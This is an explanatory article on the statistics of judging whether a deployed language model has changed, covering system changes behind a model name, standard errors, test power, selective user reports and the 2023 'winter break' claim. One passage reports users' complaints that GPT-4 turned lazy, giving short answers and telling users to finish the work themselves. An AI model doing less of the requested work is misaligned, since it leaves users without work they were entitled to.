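# Has a deployed AI model really changed? Statistical errors in before-and-after evaluation and how to avoid them

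## What counts as a change in a deployed model, and how is it measured?

Large language models are programs that write text or computer code in response to a request, called a prompt. Most people use models that a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google runs on its own machines. They reach the model through an app or through an API, an interface that lets other software send prompts and collect answers. Users see the model's name and its answers, but very little of how the provider produces them.

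In the second half of 2023, users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, and users of other models have complained since. In a reader poll by the technology magazine Android Authority, with some 1,200 votes, more than 60% said that Google's Gemini had become worse in recent months, according to Centrum.cz's *Google má problém*. The voters selected themselves and nobody tested the model, so the poll can't show whether Google changed the model, something around it, or nothing at all.

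### What can change behind one name

Users interact with a deployed system, of which the model is one part. The provider can change any part of this system without changing the model's name. At the centre are the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds to a prompt. Serving software and hardware run the weights, route each request to a model, and screen requests for safety. Settings control such things as how long the model reasons before it answers. The system prompt contains instructions that the provider places before the user's own words. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, context and instructions, for example access to the files of a programming project.

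In one month of early 2026, OpenAI changed several of them under the name GPT-5.2. The entries below come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, which cover the ChatGPT app, and its API *Changelog*.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did | Part of the system |
|---|---|---|
| January 10 | Shortened the Standard and Light thinking times of GPT-5.2 Thinking and, by mistake, the Extended one | Settings |
| January 22 | Updated the personality instructions of GPT-5.2 Instant to make it more conversational | System prompt |
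| February 3 | Shortened the Standard thinking time again, slightly | Settings |
| February 3 | Made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster in the API, with the same weights | Serving software |
| February 4 | Restored the Extended thinking time | Settings |
| February 10 | Updated the GPT-5.2 Instant model in ChatGPT and the API | The model itself |

A user of Extended thinking who complained in late January had a real change to complain about. OpenAI could also have been right if it had replied that the weights were the same. Many disputes over whether "the model" has changed arise because the two sides mean different things by the term.

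Some model names refer to exactly one snapshot, which is a fixed, dated version of a model's weights, while others are pointers that the provider moves from one snapshot to another. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, every model ID in its API permanently refers to one snapshot, including the newer IDs without a date, but some older models also have short aliases that point to the most recent snapshot. Google redirects its "latest" names with every release, after two weeks' notice by email. OpenAI moved its equivalent, chat-latest, to a new snapshot on June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. Anyone who tests one of these moving names in spring and again in autumn is probably comparing different models.

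A fixed snapshot keeps a model's weights the same, but its behavior can still change for other reasons. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding fault that had degraded image understanding in two models released three days earlier, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. In May 2025, according to its *Release Notes*, Anthropic lowered the default value of top_p, a sampling setting, from 0.999 to 0.99 for all its models, which excludes slightly more of the least likely words from the model's choices. Anthropic names an infrastructure update as the most likely cause when a previously stable model ID behaves unexpectedly. This assumes that the behavior has really changed, but if a user has seen only a few odd answers, chance is also a possible explanation.

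App users know even less about which system they are using. Anthropic sometimes revises the system prompt of its Claude apps without changing the API, and different chats receive different versions, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. In March 2026, OpenAI made the smaller GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who reach their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. Two colleagues with the same subscription can therefore be using different deployed systems on the same day. In spring 2026, three such changes made Anthropic's coding product worse while the API was unaffected, according to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

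There is also evidence for the remaining possibility, that the model has not changed at all. Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng analysed more than 1.2 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors write prompts and compare the answers of two anonymous models, according to Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?*. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. The researchers found this rise at every level of prompt difficulty, which suggests that harder prompts were not the cause. They concluded that the voters had become harder to please.

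### Capability and behaviour

A real difference in the answers can reflect a change in the model's capability, which is what it can do under some prompt, or in its behaviour, which is what it does under a given prompt. This distinction is central to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a 2023 article in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. The article discusses a widely shared paper by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, which compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 on several tasks. The paper reported a large fall in performance on one of them, saying whether a number is prime.

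All 500 of their numbers were prime. The newsletter added 500 composite numbers and found that the March snapshot almost always answered "prime" and the June snapshot almost always answered "composite". In most cases, neither did the divisions needed to check. A system that calls every number prime scores 100% on a test containing only primes, and one that calls every number composite scores 0%, but both score 50% on an equal mixture. So the model's usual guess had changed from prime to composite, while its ability to test for primes was as poor in June as in March.

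A change in behaviour can feel the same to a user as a change in capability. As AI as Normal Technology points out, someone whose carefully tuned prompt has stopped working is not much helped by knowing that a different prompt would still work. Capability is also much harder to establish than behaviour, because testers can observe only behaviour. A model that fails on twenty prompts might succeed on the twenty-first. Most before-and-after tests therefore measure behaviour on a fixed set of prompts, and a lower score is evidence about capability only after someone has tried other prompts.

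### Why every score is an estimate

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. At every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the serving software normally draws a token at random according to those probabilities. One different draw near the beginning can change the rest of the answer. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely one. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* that even then, the same model can answer differently depending on the hardware and on the other requests in the batch. Some models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, do not accept a custom temperature.

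A given system has some probability of succeeding on each prompt, and its behaviour has changed if those probabilities have changed. Even an unchanged system occasionally gives a worse answer to a prompt than it did last month.

An evaluation gives the system a set of tasks or questions, called items, and a judge (a person or another model) decides whether each answer is good. The pass rate is the share of attempts the judge accepts, so 70 accepted attempts out of 100 give a pass rate of 70%. This observed rate estimates the true pass rate, which is the share the judge would accept if the attempts continued indefinitely.

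How far apart the two usually lie follows from a short calculation. Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0. If the true pass rate is p, a single attempt has variance p(1 − p), and averaging n independent attempts divides that variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value that is due to chance:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

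With a pass rate of p = 0.7 and n = 100 attempts, the standard error is √(0.21/100), or about 4.6 percentage points. Quadrupling the number of attempts only halves it. At the same pass rate, the standard error is 3.6 points on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 items, and about 0.65 points on MATH, which has 5,000 items.

A 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed score to 1.96 above it. If testers repeated an evaluation many times and computed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For 70 successes in 100 attempts, the interval is 61% to 79%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error next to every score and warns that the simple formula assumes independent items. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 points to 1.34 when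 he accounted for the grouping. Ten prompts about one faulty program likewise provide less information than ten prompts about ten different programs.

*New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's true accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its true accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the second are less certain because chance also affects which questions enter the benchmark. The formula above fits the second and overstates the uncertainty of the first. When someone tests a model with new prompts every week, the results vary by chance in both the choice of prompts and the model's answers.

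### False alarms and missed changes

Suppose a system's pass rate over a long record is 70%, and a tester wants to know whether it has fallen. The null hypothesis is the assumption that nothing has changed, here that the true pass rate is still 70%. Before running 100 new items, the tester decides to announce a decline if 62 or fewer pass.

A false alarm is a conclusion that the system changed when it did not. This rule produces a false alarm in about 5% of tests of an unchanged system. A missed change is a real change that the test fails to detect. If the true pass rate has dropped to 60%, the system still passes 63 or more items in about 31% of tests, so those tests miss the drop. Power is the probability that a test detects a change of a given size. Here it is about 69% for a drop to 60% and about 30% for a drop to 65%.

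Changing the threshold to reduce one error increases the other. If the tester reports a change only at 58 or fewer successes, false alarms drop below 1%, but the test misses a fall to 60% about 62% of the time. Kübler and colleagues hold the false alarm rate at 5%, as most researchers do, and concede that the number has no deeper meaning. A firm deciding whether to abandon a supplier might well want a different rate from one deciding whether to look into a complaint.

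The example is simpler than most real cases, because the "before" figure is seldom known so well. It usually comes from another small test and has its own error. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For two tests of 100 items at 70%, this is 6.5 points, compared with 4.6 for a single test.

### Ten prompts each

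Few users run 100 items. If many people each try ten prompts on a model whose success rate stays at 70%, about 15% of them will see nine or ten successes, and another 15% will see five or fewer. The probability of exactly k successes is (10 choose k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(10−k), which gives 2.8% for ten, 12.1% for nine, 10.3% for five, and 4.7% for four or fewer combined.

Among 1,000 people, then, roughly 150 will see the model almost never fail, and roughly 150 will see it fail at least half the time. They have all used the same model, and they may all be reporting their results honestly. If they repeat the exercise a month later with ten new prompts, about 110 will see an apparent decline of at least three successes, and another 110 will see an apparent improvement of at least three, even though the model has not changed.

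Rising standards and small samples are two ways in which an unchanged model can appear changed. There are several others:

- People remember and share striking answers more than ordinary ones, so public reports overrepresent the best and the worst.
- A single run on each task can record a failure where the system usually succeeds, or a success where it usually fails.
- Judges disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier verdicts on the same answer.
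- People who begin to measure after an unusually bad result tend to see a recovery next, and those who begin after an unusually good one tend to see a decline, which is regression to the mean.
- The test itself can change, through new items, new grading rules or a new harness.
- Anyone who repeats a test every day will sooner or later meet a false alarm.

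## How do memorable outputs and selective reports make an unchanged model look different?

Most of what a model writes never becomes public. An answer circulates as evidence that the model has got worse only if a user notices a fault, remembers it and posts the answer, and other people share it. Ordinary answers are much more likely than striking ones to drop out at each step, so the examples that circulate can look quite unlike the answers most users received.

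### From one bad answer to a rumour

Suppose a million people each send 20 requests a week to a deployed system whose failure rate stays at 5%. The system produces about a million failures a week, and chance spreads them unevenly among users. The binomial formula used above for ten prompts gives the following split.

| Failures in 20 requests | Share of users | Users, out of a million |
|---|---|---|
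| 0 | 35.8% | 358,000 |
| 1 | 37.7% | 377,000 |
| 2 | 18.9% | 189,000 |
| 3 or 4 | 7.3% | 73,000 |
| 5 or more | 0.26% | 2,600 |

About 2,600 people see at least a quarter of their requests fail, which is at least five times the true rate. Nearly all of them had a better week before, so the model seems to them to have gotten worse. The next week, by chance, this happens to a different 2,600 people. After ten weeks, it has happened to about 25,000 people, while the 358,000 who see no failures each week have little reason to write about it.

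Striking cases are then easier to remember. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but words are easier to recall by their first letter, and 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. In another experiment, people listened to a list of 39 names, with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 who judged which sex had more names, 80 wrongly chose the one with the famous names.

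A chatbot's absurd mistake is easy to remember, as a famous name is, so people may overestimate how often such mistakes happen. Expectations can distort memory too. When Tversky and Kahneman read out pairs of words, listeners judged that related pairs such as "knife" and "fork" had occurred more often than unrelated pairs, although both had occurred equally often. Their experiments did not involve AI, but someone who has heard that a model gets worse in the evening may similarly overestimate how many of its mistakes came in the evening.

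What the public finally sees depends on three quantities:

reports = requests × failure rate × chance of reporting a failure

Suppose a model receives 20 million requests a week and fails on 5% of them, and users report one in every 1,000 failures. That produces 1,000 reports a week. Then a rumour spreads that the model has got worse. Users check answers more closely, recall older mistakes, and post them in a discussion that is already open. If they now report three in every 1,000 failures, there are 3,000 reports a week. At the original reporting rate, a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 15% or a tripling of requests would also produce 3,000. Someone who sees only the reports cannot tell which of the three has happened.

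The rumour can also start from careful work. In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD analysed thousands of coding sessions and concluded that Anthropic's Claude was reasoning less deeply. As the analysis spread, other users added their own experiences, according to Techzine. Some of that spring's complaints proved right, but a real decline and a false rumour are hard to tell apart by the number of reports because both raise it.

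Readers who treat the posts as a fair sample make the same error. *Availability*, on Read the Sequences, describes a 1978 study in which people thought homicide killed more people than suicide, although suicide was twice as common. They probably thought this because people talk about murders more.

Online discussion of AI leans towards complaint. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,000 posts from 20 Reddit forums between October 2022 and December 2025. Of the posts they classified by attitude to a model, 38% were negative and 20% positive. If each positive or negative post were about a single answer, and the model failed on 5% of requests, users would have to be about 36 times as likely to post about a failure as about a success to produce that ratio. The real figure is unknown, because people also post about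 prices, politics and censorship. But the calculation shows that negative posts can outnumber positive ones even when most answers are good.

### When selection flatters the model

Selection can also make a model look better than it is, especially at its launch. Suppose a demonstration succeeds on 30% of attempts. A presenter who tries it ten times has a 97% chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.7^10 = 0.97. Viewers who try the same request will see it fail 70% of the time on average. Enthusiastic users select in the same way when they post the best of several attempts. People who expect similar results tend to be disappointed because of regression to the mean.

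Posts about a model can become more negative while the model stays the same. Suppose the model fails 5% of the time. In the first weeks, good answers are still novel, and users post one in 1,000 successes and one in 1,000 failures, so 5% of the posts are negative. Some months later, good answers have become ordinary, and users post only one in 20,000 successes but still one in 1,000 failures. With the same 5% failure rate, 51% of the posts are now negative.

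This may be part of what happened to GPT-4, though nobody has measured these posting rates. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that negative posts about OpenAI's models steadily increased and positive ones declined in the roughly 14 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They also found that OpenAI's promises of better capabilities shaped the discussion of GPT-4o. Such promises give users a standard that the ordinary product may not meet.

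### Do people notice more faults the more they use a model?

In July 2023, amid complaints about GPT-4, OpenAI's vice president of product, Peter Welinder, denied that the company had made the model dumber. He hypothesized that people who use the model more begin to see faults they had missed earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI*. The software developer Simon Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, similarly thought it more likely that people were seeing more of the flaws because the novelty had worn off.

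Neither of them offered data. The best evidence now comes from Chatbot Arena votes, in which the share of "both are bad" verdicts on unchanged models rose month after month. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared votes on the same pair of models in the same calendar month. People who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 percentage points more likely to vote "both are bad", against an average of about 17%. This fits Welinder's hypothesis, but the comparison is between different people, and frequent voters may have been harsher from the start.

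The researchers also tracked individual voters by network address. The same voter's "both are bad" share rose by 1.90 points a month, or 1.50 points after adjusting for the number of earlier votes. About a fifth of the rise was therefore associated with practice on the site, and the rest with the passing of time. Newcomers also became harsher. By August 2024, a newcomer's first recorded vote on a given pair was 11.6 points more likely to be "both are bad" than in May 2023.

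Heavier use of one product cannot explain all of this. A broader version of the hypothesis fits better, that people get used to good AI wherever they use it and judge an unchanged model by a rising standard. The votes do not show whether people noticed more flaws, as Welinder supposed, or tolerated fewer, and the researchers did not know how much AI the voters used elsewhere. Whatever the cause, 17 of the 18 frequently judged models with fixed versions showed a significant rise in "both are bad" votes, and a company that tracked only one of those 17 would have concluded that the model had declined.

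Familiarity does not always make people harsher. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that participants rated a chatbot as more competent and more useful over successive sessions. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026) found no significant trend in physicians' ratings of a clinical assistant over five days, but only ten physicians completed all five days, too few to rule out a moderate trend. Ratings may rise while people learn to use a tool and fall once better tools are available. No study has yet followed the same people through both phases.

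Even where Welinder's hypothesis is right, the model may also have changed. The March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 behaved differently. A week after Welinder's post, OpenAI conceded that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

### Many measurements, one report

Testers who report only some of their measurements can make the same mistake as people who collect anecdotes. A tester might compare this month's answers with last month's on twenty metrics, including accuracy, length, refusals and spelling. For each metric, the tester computes a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed, and announces a change if the p-value is below 5%.

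If a tester checks twenty independent metrics on an unchanged system, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95^20, or 36%. The chance of at least one is 64%. If the tester then reports only the metric that moved, the report is misleading even though the calculation is correct.

Real metrics are often correlated; for example, a longer answer may also contain more errors. Correlation lowers the chance of at least one false alarm, but the average number remains one per twenty tests. The false alarms occur in groups, and several metrics that shift in the same direction look especially convincing.

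The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 metrics, each p-value must be below 0.25% to count as significant, and the chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) used the correction to study how the date in a system prompt affects six models on four benchmarks. Without it, the 24 comparisons would have had a 71% chance of at least one false alarm if they were independent. The correction also makes real changes harder to detect. In one comparison, a date found by searching for dates that disturbed the model lowered the score by 15.6 points, but with 96 items the drop was not significant after correction.

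A correction for multiple tests works only if someone knows how many tests were run. If twenty people each test one metric and only the one with a striking result posts it, readers can't correct for the other nineteen tests.

Selection can also happen after publication. In the 2023 comparison of GPT-4 snapshots, the June version seemed slightly better at a visual reasoning problem, but the prime-number result became the best known. Headline writers asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, according to Scientific American.

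### The "winter break" claim

In late November 2023, users began to complain that GPT-4 had become lazy, giving short answers or telling them to fill in the rest themselves. On December 8, OpenAI replied that it had not updated the model since November 11, according to Science Times (2023). Some users then suggested that the model had learned from its training text that people slow down in December.

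Rob Lynch, a developer, tested the idea on December 11. He sent GPT-4 Turbo the same programming request 954 times through the API. The system prompt gave a date in May for half of the runs and a date in December for the other half. The answers averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a gap of 5%. Willison records that a t-test, which compares two averages, gave a p-value below 0.00000023.

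The post received at least 2,300 likes, according to SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses*. News sites made its claim simpler and stronger. Wccftech's *A Statistically Significant Test Proves That OpenAI’s GPT-4 Turbo is Particularly Lazy* presented a result from one prompt as proof and gave the lengths in tokens instead of characters. TechRadar's *AI might take a ‘winter break’* cautioned that one test was not enough, but mentioned one successful reproduction and no failed ones.

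Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, reported on December 12 that he could not reproduce the result with a sample of 240. He also objected that the lengths do not follow the normal distribution (bell curve) that the t-test assumes. He found no difference when he used a test better suited to such data, according to van der Watt (2023), in *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*.

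The failed replication is a stronger objection than the one about the bell curve. Averages of 477 answers are close to normally distributed even when the individual lengths are not, unless a few extreme answers dominate. As for the replication, Lynch's figures imply that individual answers typically varied by about 630 characters around their average. If the gap was real and as large as he found, a test with 240 answers for each month would detect it about 96% of the time, or about 74% if 240 was the total for both months.

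Luck is a poor explanation for Lynch's own result, however. Even if 1,000 people had run such a test and only the most extreme result had become public, the chance of a p-value that low would be about 1 in 4,400. There was probably a real difference between his two sets of answers, and the mistake was to attribute it to winter. He had compared one May date with one December date on a single prompt. If every date slightly affects the answers to a given prompt, the answers for almost any two dates will differ significantly in a large enough sample, and December will have the shorter answers about half the time.

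Later research supports this reading. Zahran and colleagues found that a model's answers to the same prompt under two plausible dates between 2024 and 2026 differed in length by 5% to 27% on average, depending on the model. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with every date of 2024. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions differed by up to 6 percentage points between the best and worst dates, but the scores followed no common trend over the year. A given date moved two models' scores on the same questions in the same direction 51% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. This study did not measure answer length, and neither study included GPT-4 Turbo, so the original claim has not been tested directly.

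Even a real gap of 5% would not explain the complaints. According to SlashGear, Arawjo pointed out that a gap this small was not something users would notice. Given the variation in Lynch's data, a single December answer would be shorter than a single May answer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Users may still have been right that the model had become lazy. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2024 that ChatGPT should now be much less lazy.

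### Random samples, denominators and metrics named in advance

A provider can avoid the reporting filter by drawing a random sample of all conversations and having judges assess every conversation in the sample. In the example with the 5% failure rate, a sample of 1,000 requests contains about 50 failures, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points for the rate. The number of failures in the sample stays at about 50 if a rumour triples the number of reports, but rises to about 150 if the failure rate triples. Since judges become harsher over time, the sample should include saved answers from earlier months, mixed in with the new ones. Chen and colleagues recommend fixed pairs of prompts and answers as a strict reference of this kind.

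Users cannot sample other people's conversations, but they can log their own. A programming team might record every request it sends and use a random number generator to pick 50 a month before anyone looks at the results. If the team instead picks the conversations that people remember, it will only be collecting more anecdotes.

Knowing the total number of requests helps even without random sampling. Twelve failures in a week are a 30% failure rate if the user made 40 requests, but 5% if the user made 240. A user who posts twelve screenshots of failures should therefore say how many requests produced them, and whether that count includes every request in the period. Dividing the number of complaints a provider receives by the number of requests corrects for growth in use, but not for a rumour's effect on people's willingness to complain.

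Testers should also write down the metric, the prompts, the number of runs and the threshold before they see any results. *Interrupting the Loop* (2026), a study of how changes of subject affect text from language models, recorded four predictions after several rounds of exploratory tests, then tested them on ten new story premises. The main effect held up, but another prediction failed because text scored higher on connection when the researchers reset the model's context than when they kept it. A similar plan for the winter claim would have specified a set of varied prompts, all twelve months and answer length as the only outcome.

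## How small a change can a small test detect?

Even a random sample of items, scored on a metric chosen in advance, can be too small to show whether a system has changed. Suppose a team runs 50 tasks on a deployed system before an update and 50 different tasks after it, and the number of passes falls from 32 to 27, a drop of ten percentage points. If the true pass rate stayed at 59% throughout, two such tests would still differ by at least ten points, in either direction, about 36% of the time.

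### From the standard error to the number of items

As in the earlier example of two 100-item tests, the squared standard errors of two independent scores add up. With pass rates p₁ and p₂ and n₁ and n₂ items, this gives:

standard error of the difference = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

If both tests have n items and pass rates close to p, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √(2p(1 − p)/n), or 1.41 times the standard error of one score. Miller points out that anyone can calculate it from two published scores and their standard errors, even if the tests used different random selections of questions.

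The usual test announces a change when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction, which keeps false alarms at 5%. Suppose the true change is exactly 1.96 standard errors. The observed differences scatter around that value, so half of them fall short of the threshold, and the power is only 50%. Researchers commonly ask for 80%. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the mean, so the true change must exceed the threshold by 0.84 standard errors:

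smallest detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error ≈ 2.8 × standard error

Solving for the number of items per version needed to detect a change of size δ gives:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% requires 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25)/0.01, or about 385 items per version. Detecting a fall from 60% to 55% requires about 1,530 per version, because halving the change roughly quadruples the number of items needed. The table applies the rule to pass rates near 60%.

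| Items per version | Standard error of the difference (points) | Smallest detectable change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15.5 | 43 |
| 50 | 9.8 | 27 |
| 100 | 6.9 | 19 |
| 200 | 4.9 | 14 |
| 500 | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 6.1 |
| 5,000 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

With 50 items per version, a test can reliably detect a fall from a 60% pass rate only if the rate drops to about 33% or lower. About 83% of such tests would miss a fall to 50%. A small test that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed. Even if 30 of 50 items pass for each version, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 19 percentage points to a rise of 19.

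Few reports of a null result include this calculation, but *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of drift in the stored memories of language models, does. With 172 cases, it found a difference of 0.009 in drift score between two set-ups. The smallest difference it could have detected with 80% power was about 0.033, and detecting a difference of 0.009 would have taken 10 to 15 times as many cases. The paper concludes that its data cannot distinguish a small effect from none.

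Large benchmarks have the same problem when the models' scores are close. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. For four of the nine pairs of neighbours in the ranking, the benchmark was too small to detect a gap of the displayed size with 80% power. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software package for comparing evaluations, cites a similar finding from 2020 that many standard language test sets were too small for the effects that papers claimed.

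Testers can detect smaller changes without adding more new items. With 50 items after the update, enlarging the baseline to 5,000 items lowers the smallest detectable change from 27 points to about 19, but further baseline items barely reduce it. Testers who care only about declines can lower the threshold from 1.96 to 1.64 standard errors and need about 21% fewer items. The largest gain usually comes from giving both versions the same items. Kübler and colleagues calculate that, in a typical comparison of a model with an optimised copy of itself, treating the two scores as independent overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2.

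### Why significant results from weak tests exaggerate

Suppose an update lowers a system's true pass rate from 60% to 58%, and 1,000 teams each compare 200 items before the update with 200 after it. The standard error of the difference is 4.9 points, so a team gets a significant result only if it observes a difference of at least 9.6 points. About 69 of the 1,000 teams do, so the test's power is about 7%.

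Of these 69 teams, about 60 find a decline and nine find an improvement, so about one in eight significant results has the wrong sign. Every significant decline is at least 4.8 times as large as the true one, and the average significant difference is almost 12 points, nearly six times the true size. If the other 931 teams don't post their results, the public will see about 60 steep declines and nine clear improvements, and none of the published results will show a drop as small as the true one, two points.

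Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the two mistakes type M errors (magnitude) and type S errors (sign). If D is the size of the true effect, s the standard error, and Φ(x) the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, then:

power = Φ(D/s − 1.96) + Φ(−D/s − 1.96)

The first term is the chance of a significant result with the right sign, and the second is the chance of one with the wrong sign. The type S error rate is the second term divided by the sum. In the example, D/s is 0.41 and the terms are 6.0% and 0.9%. At 80% power, sign errors almost never occur and the average exaggeration is only 12%. Gelman and Carlin find that exaggeration becomes a problem below about 50% power and sign errors below about 10%.

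In one of Gelman and Carlin's examples, a psychology study had reported that voting preferences differed by 17 percentage points between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. Given what political scientists know about the stability of voting preferences, Gelman and Carlin considered 2 points a generous guess at the true difference. If that guess was right, the study had 6% power. A significant result would have had a 24% chance of having the wrong sign, and would have exaggerated the difference 9.7 times on average.

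This calculation needs an estimate of the true effect from outside the test. A team that observes a 12-point drop with 200 items per version and puts 12 points into the power formula will get 69% power. But the observed drop may exaggerate the true one, because only large drops are significant in a test this small. Experiments on open models give some idea of realistic effect sizes for changes in how a provider runs a model. When Kübler and colleagues stored some of Llama 3.1 8B's intermediate results at lower numerical precision, its accuracy fell by 0.79 points. Detecting a drop of that size near a 60% pass rate takes about 60,000 items per version if the two samples are independent. A serious fault can lower accuracy far more, so testers should calculate power for several plausible effect sizes.

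In *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type*, Gelman (2016) writes that he would not typically use these tools himself, because he does not want to summarise evidence by statistical significance at all. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising, since the 2014 article had recommended the calculations quite forcefully. The dispute does not affect the arithmetic, but it points to a remedy, which is to publish every result, because the exaggeration arises when people pick out the significant ones. If all 1,000 teams published their estimates with intervals, the average estimate would be close to the true 2 points.

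### Why the usual interval fails on small sets

The interval introduced earlier, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent values are approximately normally distributed. It also uses the observed pass rate to calculate the standard error. With few items, both the normal approximation and the calculated standard error can be badly wrong.

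If a system passes 20 of 20 items, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. If it passes 19, the interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%. A system with a true pass rate of 95% gets a perfect score in 36% of such tests, and the interval then excludes the true rate, so only about 64% of the supposed 95% intervals contain it.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often different kinds of confidence interval contain the true pass rate. They drew 100 true pass rates at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 tests for each, with 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. The usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which testers compute by repeatedly resampling their own data, also fell short of 95%.

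Two alternatives did well, including on small sets. The Wilson interval contains every true rate p for which the observed rate p̂ would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from p instead of p̂. Solving the resulting quadratic equation, with z = 1.96, gives:

Wilson interval = [p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100% for 20 successes in 20 trials, and from 76% to 99% for 19 successes in 20. It always stays between 0% and 100%, and its width is never zero.

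The Bayesian alternative starts from a prior, a distribution describing the tester's beliefs about the pass rate before the test. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally likely. After S successes and F failures, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + F), and its middle 95% is the interval. For 19 successes in 20, this interval also runs from 76% to 99%.

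To compare two versions, a tester can draw a few thousand values from each version's distribution and subtract them in pairs. Suppose 35 of 50 items pass before an update and 28 of 50 different items pass after it. The standard test gives a p-value of about 0.14, which is not significant, while the Bayesian calculation gives a probability of about 93% that the pass rate fell. The second figure sounds much more alarming, but it depends on a prior that treats the two pass rates as unrelated and gives no special weight to the possibility that nothing changed. Someone with good reason to believe that the provider did not change the system should assign a much lower probability to a decline.

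More recent simulations by Ian Arawjo, who could not reproduce the "winter break" result in 2023, partly contradict these recommendations. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. But for two versions tested on the same items, an older formula by Bonett and Price was more reliable in the worst cases than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 items.

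Miller recommends the usual interval with large benchmarks in mind, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works for those. On a set of 20 or 50 items, the Wilson interval is safer, but it is still wide because there are so few items. For 12 successes in 20, it runs from 39% to 78%.

### Related items count for less

All these formulas assume independent items, but a model that misreads a passage may get most of the questions about it wrong. Suppose each group of related questions contains m items and the correlation between the results of two items in the same group is ρ. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

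effective number of items = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

As ρ rises from 0 to 1, the effective number of items falls from the total number of items to the number of groups. For example, if a test has 200 prompts, with ten questions on each of 20 documents, and ρ is 0.3, the divisor is 3.7 and the prompts are equivalent to about 54 independent ones. Near a 60% pass rate, this raises the smallest detectable change from 14 points to 26.

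Miller's formula for clustered standard errors estimates the correlation from the data. For every pair of items in the same group, it multiplies their deviations from the mean and adds the product to the ordinary variance. When items in a group tend to succeed or fail together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the groups are the same size, a tester can get nearly the same result by averaging the scores within each group and treating the averages as the data.

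Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The effective sample size in the last column is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio between the two errors.

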